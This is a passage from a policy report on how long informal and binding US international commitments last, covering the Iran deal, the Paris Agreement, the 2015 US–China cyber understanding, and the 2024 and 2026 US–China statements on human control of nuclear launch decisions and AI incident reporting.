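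Some informal arrangements are proposed but never agreed, so looking only at promises leaders made also gives too favourable a picture of such arrangements. In 2013 Obama proposed that he and Putin jointly declare a lower limit of about 1,000 warheads, partly to avoid a Senate vote. Moscow refused to consider it without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. A joint declaration could avoid the Senate, but Obama still needed Putin's agreement, just as Putin later needed Trump's.

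## Do such promises outlast the leaders who made them?

Most binding agreements outlast the leaders who made them, because new presidents usually leave their predecessors' commitments in place. But a president who wants to end an executive agreement or a political commitment can generally do so alone, and recent presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved. Treaties last longer on average, though it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the Senate's vote.

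### How long agreements stay in force

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared how long US treaties and executive agreements lasted. He used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list, and counted an agreement as ended when the department dropped it from a later edition. His data cover 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012. He identified the treaties by the document number each receives when it goes to the Senate.

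Many agreements were still in force in the final year, so Nyarko could not simply average their lifetimes. He used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. His main model estimates the risk that an agreement will end in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk for an agreement that has lasted t years. The variable x is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and β measures how much being a treaty changes the risk. If β is negative, treaties are less likely to end. The full model has similar terms for other characteristics.

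Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, by a margin too large to put down to chance. The result held after he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the party balance in the Senate.

Few agreements of any kind ended. The figures in Nyarko's earlier draft imply that about 1,500, or one in five, left the list, which is just over 1% a year of those in force. At a steady 1.2% a year, about 70% of agreements would survive for 30 years. If being a treaty halved that risk, an assumption made only for illustration, about 83% would. Most executive agreements can therefore last through several presidencies even if their risk of ending is much higher than that of treaties.

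*Treaties in Force* lists only binding agreements, so the study cannot show how long political commitments last. It also leaves out secret agreements.

### Do presidents send sturdier bargains to the Senate?

Nyarko's explanation resembles Martin's argument that going through a Senate vote signals commitment. But the data could look the same if the agreements presidents sent to the Senate would have lasted anyway. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs*, suggests that a president who is confident of approval may choose a treaty to avoid a quarrel with senators. Senators may also insist on a treaty when an agreement would bring large benefits or burdens, and such agreements may last longer whatever their form.

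Senators have sometimes chosen the form of an agreement themselves. According to Swaine, the Senate, not the Soviet Union, made Carter submit SALT II as a treaty. For the 2002 arms treaty, the United States first proposed parallel nonbinding pledges. Russia wanted binding commitments, but the demand for a treaty came from US senators. In such cases, the form is weak evidence of how committed the president is.

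Agreements may also be short-lived by design. The START I arms treaty expired on schedule in December 2009, and Nyarko's method counts that as an ending just like a withdrawal. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, calls this a major flaw. Among the 76 agreements that included the United States in her random sample from around the world, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date.

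Governments often replace an agreement that has expired. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas for a limited period because Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares while African producers expected theirs to grow. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. An agreement with fixed quotas and no end date might never have won enough support. AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee market, so an end date in an AI agreement would not show that the governments signing it lacked commitment.

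The list can also make agreements look more reliable than they are. Swaine notes that an agreement may stay on it for years after governments have begun to violate or ignore it. Individual cases show more clearly what happens when a new president dislikes a predecessor's promise.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 was a detailed political commitment with unusually strong verification. For 15 years, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and to enrich it to no more than 3.67%, far below the level of about 90% that weapons usually need. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor Iran's enrichment plants continuously. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions.

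Lawfare reports that Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked the State Department why the text of the deal sent to Congress had no signatures. In a letter that November, the department answered that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement". According to TheBlaze's *State Department Says Iran Nuke Deal Never Signed* (2015), the letter added that the deal's success would not depend on whether it was legally binding. The department was relying on inspections and the threat to restore sanctions.

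Those safeguards worked against Iranian cheating. By January 2016 Iran had removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Twice in 2016 Iran slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, but it came back under each time.

The safeguards did not keep the United States in the Iran nuclear deal. Donald Trump had campaigned against it, and objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving. He needed no vote or notice period, and Iran had no legal claim that Washington recognised. The Obama administration had only waived many of the sanctions, which remained in US law, so Trump could restore them by ending the waivers. He did this in August and November.

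Even the binding part of the arrangement may have left the United States free to do this. Congressional testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2018), a think tank that opposed the deal, cites the view that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal did not legally require the United States to lift its own sanctions.

Iran kept to the limits for about another year while European governments looked for ways to protect its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level. In 2021 it restricted inspections and began enriching uranium to 60%. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level.

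The United States also lost some influence by leaving. The Security Council resolution let participants in the deal restore UN sanctions if Iran broke it. When the United States tried to do so in 2020, most Council members said it had given up that right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, restored the sanctions in September 2025.

A treaty might have lasted longer, but Obama could not have got one through the Senate. The opposition that made ratification impossible also helped produce a successor who wanted to leave. The deal's collapse is therefore better evidence of what can happen when half the political system rejects a promise than of how much legal form matters. An AI agreement with China supported by only one party would face the same danger.

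### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change was a binding executive agreement, but Trump has withdrawn the United States from it twice. WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories Paris Agreement United States of America* gives the dates up to 2021, and the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025) gives those of the second withdrawal.

| Date | What the United States did |
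|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | Signed under Obama |
| 3 September 2016 | Accepted the agreement without a Senate vote |
| 4 November 2019 | Gave notice of withdrawal under Trump |
| 4 November 2020 | Left |
| 20 January 2021 | Accepted the agreement again on Biden's first day in office |
| 19 February 2021 | Became a party again |
| 27 January 2025 | Gave notice of withdrawal in Trump's second term |
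| 27 January 2026 | Left |

The agreement's own rules slowed the first exit. A country must wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it before giving notice, and another year before it can leave. Trump announced his decision in June 2017, but the rules barred formal notice until November 2019. Pompeo, by then secretary of state, notified the United Nations (2019) on the first day allowed.

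The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election, which Trump lost, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days before Biden rejoined. Rejoining restarted the three-year wait before a country can give notice of withdrawal, but that wait had ended by the time Trump returned to office, so his second exit took only one year.

The Paris Agreement's withdrawal rules delayed the American exit but not the change in policy. When Trump announced the first exit, he said the United States would immediately stop carrying out the agreement, which he could do because its emissions pledge was nonbinding. A notice period in an AI agreement would have the same weakness unless the agreement's limits stayed binding until the exit took effect.

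### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a US–China promise about AI is the understanding on cyber theft that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records the central promise that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". It covered trade secrets and confidential business information, but only if the theft was meant to give companies a competitive advantage.

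This wording left large gaps. It allowed each government to spy for military or political reasons, and either could deny that it had "knowingly" supported a hacker. The fact sheet also used "agree" many times, despite the State Department's advice to avoid the word in nonbinding texts.

The two leaders described the promise slightly differently at their news conference, according to the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama repeated the condition about commercial advantage. Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said only that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property.

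To support the promise, the presidents also set up twice-yearly meetings where ministers would review how well each side answered requests for help with investigations, and a hotline for disputes about those requests. Neither country could inspect the other's computers, so each had to rely on its own intelligence agencies and private security companies to check the other's compliance.

One of those companies, FireEye, published the best-known figures in its June 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*. It counted 262 break-ins by groups based in China, 182 of which affected the networks of US organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) notes that FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but found only 13 breaking into companies in the United States, Europe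 and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). But most of the decline in hacking came before the promise. *Red Line Drawn* dates the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, and links it to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and action by the US government. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and by August his administration was preparing to use them against China.

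According to SecurityWeek, FireEye saw a sharper fall just before the summit, when the threat of sanctions was strongest. China may therefore have begun to retreat under pressure before it agreed to the understanding, though the understanding may also have helped keep the numbers low afterwards.

FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the apparent decline may have come from Chinese hackers hiding their intrusions better. Will Glass, an analyst at the company, told FCW that China was not necessarily "packing up and going home" but seemed to be recalculating how to use cyber espionage.

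On paper, the promise survived the change of US president. In October 2017 officials from the Trump administration and China said they would continue to carry out the 2015 understanding. A year later, a senior National Security Agency official, Rob Joyce, said China was well beyond the bounds of that understanding. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and others, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated China's 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation.

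If the US findings are correct, China broke the promise, although it was the United States whose leader had changed. By 2018, relations had worsened and the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods over a wider set of complaints. China may have concluded that restraint in hacking would no longer protect it from economic penalties. This suggests that if an AI promise depends on the threat of sanctions or chip controls, the United States has to be willing to withhold those penalties while China complies. Otherwise, China gains nothing by complying.

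### Leaving treaties that the Senate approved

A two-thirds Senate vote has not stopped presidents from withdrawing from treaties. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because he wanted to build missile defences it prohibited. In 2019 Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to five and which had eliminated a whole class of US and Soviet land-based missiles. The United States had accused Russia for years of deploying a missile the treaty banned, and its NATO allies supported the accusation. In 2020 Trump left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

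Trump is taking the United States out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which it ratified in 1992 with the Senate's consent. On 7 January 2026, he signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The administration gave formal notice on 27 February, and the exit will take effect a year later, according to the United Nations' notice (*United States of America*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* reports that the United States is the first country to announce that it wants to leave the convention.

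Some opponents dispute that a president can withdraw from a treaty alone. *Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty* (2026), a statement from an environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity, calls the withdrawal illegal in its title. The Constitution says how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end the treaty. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a similar case over the ABM Treaty.

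Congress has tried to restrict how presidents leave treaties. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law, which no president has tested, forbids a president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

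### How much durability does a Senate vote buy?

The treaties in these cases lasted much longer than the commitments that presidents made alone. The table counts only the time when each was in effect for the United States.

| Commitment | Approved by the Senate? | Time in effect | Changes of party in the White House it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Almost 30 years | 3 |
| INF Treaty | Yes | 31 years | 3 |
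| Open Skies Treaty | Yes | Almost 19 years | 1 |
| UN climate convention | Yes | Almost 33 years when the exit takes effect | 4 |
| Iran nuclear deal | No | A little over 2 years | 0 |
| Paris Agreement, first period | No | 4 years | 0 |
| Paris Agreement, second period | No | Almost 5 years | 0 |

Every treaty in the table survived at least one change of party, while the Iran deal and both periods of US membership in the Paris Agreement ended under the first president from the other party. But the table lists only commitments that presidents abandoned. The hotline and Incidents at Sea agreements also had no Senate vote, and both lasted through several changes of party. Reagan kept to the SALT II limits for more than five years after Carter left office.

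Trump also made every exit in the table except the one from the ABM Treaty. He left both Senate-approved treaties and executive commitments, so the president's views seem to matter more than the legal form. In his first term, though, he left the Paris Agreement but stayed in the climate convention. The Senate's approval of the convention might have contributed to this, but the convention also required much less of the United States.

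The text of each agreement set its notice period. The three arms treaties required six months' notice, and the climate convention requires a year. The Paris Agreement, which had no Senate vote, also required a year's notice, in addition to the initial three-year wait. Nyarko cites a finding by Koremenos that 70% of a random sample of international agreements contained a withdrawal clause. Negotiators could therefore put a long notice period into an executive agreement on AI. A political commitment could contain one too, but a president would have no legal duty to respect it.

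Senate approval may even make it harder to rejoin an agreement after leaving it. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement with a single document, but lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the climate convention under the Senate's 1992 vote or would need another two-thirds vote. A president would have to settle that question before returning to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement.

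A Senate vote is mainly evidence that both political parties supported an agreement when the United States joined it. That should lower the risk of an early exit, but the benefit may be modest. In the earlier model of mutual restraint, cutting the risk of turnover from 10% to 5% per period would let a promise survive four periods of hidden cheating instead of three. Faster detection could achieve as much without a Senate vote.

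The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) lists implementing legislation among the main factors in how the United States can leave a commitment. If Congress wrote AI limits into a statute, they would remain in force after a president left the agreement, as the law on conflict diamonds would. But existing sanctions laws made it easier for Trump to leave the Iran nuclear deal.

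## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear launch decisions in 2024?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They reached the agreement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. The commitment is one sentence long, and each government published it in its own readout.

### Two readouts and no joint text

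The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." In the Chinese foreign ministry's English version, the presidents "stressed the need," and the rest of the sentence is identical. The newsletter Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints both accounts in full.

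In the slightly different Chinese-language account, which Han and Yang wrote for the state news agency Xinhua, the presidents took the view that the decision "should" stay under human control. The Chinese word, *yīng*, can also mean "shall" in a treaty, but nothing else in this news report suggests a legal duty.

The two governments' accounts differ more in the sentences around the promise. In the American readout, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed that military AI should develop "in a prudent and responsible manner." The Chinese accounts include neither point and otherwise refer only to international cooperation and to AI that benefits everyone. The nuclear sentence is therefore the only statement about military AI that both governments published.

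No version of that sentence contains the words "artificial intelligence". Its link to AI comes from the surrounding passage and from officials' comments. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it was the first such statement by the United States and China (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He also said the readout would state it "as an agreement", although the published verb was "affirmed".

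This political commitment had no signed text, and neither government agreed to inspect the other, exchange information or report on its actions. The administration probably did not have to report the commitment to Congress, because the reporting rules exempt the published outcomes of summits. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would honor the commitment, he replied, "No, obviously not."

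### The declarations before and after Lima

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in July 2022, in a working paper submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to maintaining "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the working paper also called for procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis.

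The United States then tried to persuade other countries to accept the same rule. In February 2023, at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague, it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The draft's nuclear sentence, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, repeated the 2022 language. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, wanted countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the rule too. "The more countries we can have adopt them, the better," she said of such norms, according to the US broadcaster VOA.

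No other country publicly signed the draft, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS. In November 2023 the United States launched a revised declaration without the nuclear sentence. Jenkins said talks with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". Under the final declaration, senior officials should still oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", a category that presumably includes nuclear systems.

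More countries joined after the change. The law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives a total of 54 by March 2024, and Su and colleagues count 58 by that November. But the nuclear sentence probably hadn't kept most of them away, because more than 60 countries accepted it at the next REAIM summit.

That summit met in Seoul in September 2024 and adopted a nonbinding Blueprint for Action, which contained the 2022 wording. The nuclear-armed states that endorsed it were the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not endorse it. The White House had already disclosed that China was refusing to reserve launch decisions for humans, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

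American officials were also pressing China directly. Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI risks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from the two countries held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That month, a US official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons.

| Text | Nuclear promise | Endorsed by | China |
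|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | "Informing and executing" decisions | 3 states | No |
| Draft Political Declaration, February 2023 | Same as 2022 | United States only | No |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | None | More than 50 states | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | None | 58 states by November 2024 | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Same as 2022 | More than 60 states | No |
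| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | 2 states | Yes |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | None | 45 states | No |

China therefore accepted a promise in Lima like the one it had declined in Seoul two months before. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two governments had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. The Lima promise may have been easier to accept because it covers only the nuclear decision itself, while the Seoul text called for human involvement in everything that informs or executes that decision. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States instead of joining a text that other countries had drafted.

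Support for the REAIM process fell after Lima. Its third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, drew 85 countries, but only 35 endorsed the final document on the day, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The Spanish Foreign Ministry's list of endorsing countries, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later grew to 45. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements.

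Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña document. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, notes that at least one of the two had supported each earlier REAIM text, and that both had supported the first. (Reuters instead described China as absent from the 2023 list.)

The A Coruña document also does not mention human control of nuclear weapons, although a commission that advised the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That could explain why a binding agreement failed, but it explains less well why the nonbinding sentence is missing, since four nuclear-armed states had accepted that sentence 17 months earlier.

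### From sensor to order

The Lima promise covers one step in a longer process. In simplified form, a country that believes it is under nuclear attack would go through these steps:

1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles.
2. Computers combine the signals, and officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real.
3. Military commanders brief the country's leader and present prepared options, each with its own targets.
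4. The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
5. A communications network carries the order, with codes to prove that it is genuine.
6. Crews check the codes and launch the weapons.

Biden and Xi agreed that a person should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the steps before that decision, in which an AI system could identify an attack, estimate its size or recommend a response. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less, so a leader would have only minutes to question the system's output.

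A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why the earlier steps matter. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. The system had registered reflected sunlight as launches. Petrov worked at the second step, so a government could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep the Lima promise.

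Even a very accurate warning system can mislead the person deciding whether to launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, there would be an average of ten attacks, of which the system would detect 9.9, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was real would be 9.9 ÷ 109.9, or about 9%. A leader who knew only that the system caught 99% of attacks might assume that an alarm was almost certainly real.

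In practice the leader would also consider the political situation and evidence from other sensors. But people tend to rely too much on automated advice in some circumstances and too little in others. Su and colleagues warn of both errors and note that a mistake about an incoming attack could lead to a nuclear response.

The 2022 wording would cover more of the process, because "informing" a decision includes the first three steps and "executing" it includes the last two. But the three governments did not define "involvement", so an officer who approved every AI assessment without checking it would arguably be involved. The nuclear-armed states also have different rules about who may order a launch, which makes a common definition harder to write.

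The Lima sentence is unclear even about what counts as the decision. A leader could order in advance that a machine launch nuclear weapons if it detects a nuclear attack and loses contact with the government. One could argue that the machine would be making the decision, because it would determine whether an attack had happened and therefore whether to launch. One could also argue, less convincingly, that the leader made the decision by switching the system on.

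Some dangers would remain under any of these wordings. For example, AI could help conventional weapons find and hit mobile missile launchers. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons this way might use them early in a crisis, even with a person in control at every step.

AI may still be useful in other parts of the process, since better software might recognise a false alarm sooner and leave the leader more time. The advocacy group Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* supports using AI in early warning and communications while humans make the final decision. A promise to protect decision time might therefore be more useful than a ban on AI in warning systems. In 2025, a group of Nobel laureates proposed measures to preserve that time, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026).

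### How much was the promise worth?

Both governments probably gave up very little by making this promise. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that a country would hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. An American official had already said that keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions was long-standing US policy. Few leaders, moreover, would want a machine, or the officers who maintain it, to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

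But GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that Beijing resisted the promise for months, which is hard to explain if it required no concession from China. Chinese officials may have objected to American wording, wanted something in return or hoped to keep their options open. Whatever the reason, they gave up a position they had defended, and the United States learned something it had not known in September.

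Sullivan defended the sentence mainly as a beginning. He argued that the greater danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, but he did not predict that further steps would follow.

The results on that measure have been mixed. Trump and Xi took up AI again in 2026, so the subject stayed on the agenda after the change of president. But the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima has not become the basis of a wider rule. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS.

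Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word. Arms inspectors have usually looked for physical evidence, such as missiles or nuclear material, and Su and colleagues think that approach suits AI poorly. Satellites cannot show what software runs in a command bunker. Even an inspector inside the bunker could not be sure the same software would run during a war.

In the earlier model of mutual restraint, this would mean that cheating could stay hidden indefinitely, so a promise could survive only if neither side would gain by cheating. That is probably true of launch decisions in peacetime. The Lima promise is weakest for a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, because an automatic system would offer a way to guarantee retaliation.

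Private security companies could find evidence of hacking that violated the 2015 cyber understanding, because hackers break into other people's computers. A hidden change to launch software might leave no trace outside the government that made it. As an informal check, officials could still explain their launch procedures to each other, and intelligence agencies could look for contradictions.

### What the two countries have written into their own rules

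Congress legislated on the subject the month after Lima, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The provision, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards in how weapons function or how messages from commanders are checked. It also declares that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

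Section 1638 probably did not result from the Lima meeting, since Encode, which helped develop it, describes extensive work with the armed services committees beforehand. Biden and Xi reserved the decision for a person, while Congress mostly addressed how the order reaches the weapon and who acts on it. An automatic launch system would be hard to reconcile with the section's requirement for human action. But neither the act nor the Lima sentence stops AI from shaping the warning and advice that a president receives.

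The provision is also weaker than a ban. Its official title begins "Sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Legislators normally use that phrase for opinions that nobody can enforce, and the provision's operative verb is "should".

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a legal ban. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) states that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief." According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, the bill would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, and would restrict its use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Congress passed it, US law would require human control of nuclear launch whatever happened to the promise with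 China, but the ban as summarised would not cover the use of AI in early warning.

In its best-known policy on military AI, a 2021 position paper, China declared that countries should never use military AI to start a war or "pursue hegemony", and proposed that each state create a way to hold people accountable for its use. The paper contained no rule specific to nuclear launch, so Xi's statement in Lima went further. China discloses less than the United States about its nuclear chain of command, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the People's Liberation Army changed any procedure as a result of Xi's statement.

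## What did Trump and Xi agree about AI in 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in 2026 to hold government talks on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Both governments published those promises. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the two presidents also agreed that people must be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has put that in writing.

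Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their agreements on AI were political commitments, so Congress did not vote on them.

### From Beijing to Washington

CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, says that Trump and Xi had a constructive exchange on AI at their May summit and agreed to hold talks between their governments. The summit mainly revived a promise that Xi and Joe Biden had made in 2023, which led to one known meeting, in Geneva in 2024. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told the broadcaster that the two sides had also reached an understanding in principle in May about a channel for communicating about incidents.

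Officials turned these ideas into commitments in September, during trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said the two men would run the AI dialogue under the existing trade mechanism and had already held a first session on the technology's risks and benefits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the United States proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

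In public, Trump seemed to want no agreement. On 24 September, the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said that China felt the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By 26 September both governments had announced the dialogue and the channel.

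A near miss at sea may have made the channel more urgent. On 18 September, CNN reported that a US military intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, US aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation.

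The commentary suggests that this story led to the incident channel, but that is a guess based on Bessent and He beginning their talks two days after CNN published it. Neither government has linked the two events, and if Rudd is right about May, officials were discussing a channel months before the story appeared.

### Two accounts of the September summit

The White House published the US account as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today reprinted its contents in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its account as a list of eight points, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two accounts of the AI commitments are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording together.

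| Subject | US fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Its next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The incident channel | The countries agreed to establish it | The countries agree to establish it |
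| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | AI |
| Agreement to change the name | Yes | Not mentioned |

The main disagreement is over what to call AI. Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call it "super intelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The fact sheet says the two leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

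When reporters asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" the name. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. The most likely explanation is that Xi listened politely and the White House recorded his politeness as agreement.

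A later administration that wanted to report less could claim that an "SI incident" involves only the most powerful systems. Trump's officials plainly mean AI in general, but researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in an essay in November. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", so it would not support the narrower reading.

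The dispute over the name also shows how far one government's account can go beyond what the other accepts. This is a reason for caution about the military promise, because the only account of it is American.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

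The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese account also says both sides promised more cooperation on AI and a plan of action for the wider relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States had not published its own account when the Straits Times article appeared.

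Trump was more specific in Washington the next day, telling reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were going to create "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would restrict or when officials would negotiate them, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ.

Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview the same day, 20 November, and called it one of the trip's main achievements. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's remark about human control comes closest, but it was about AI in general and described what the countries "should" do.

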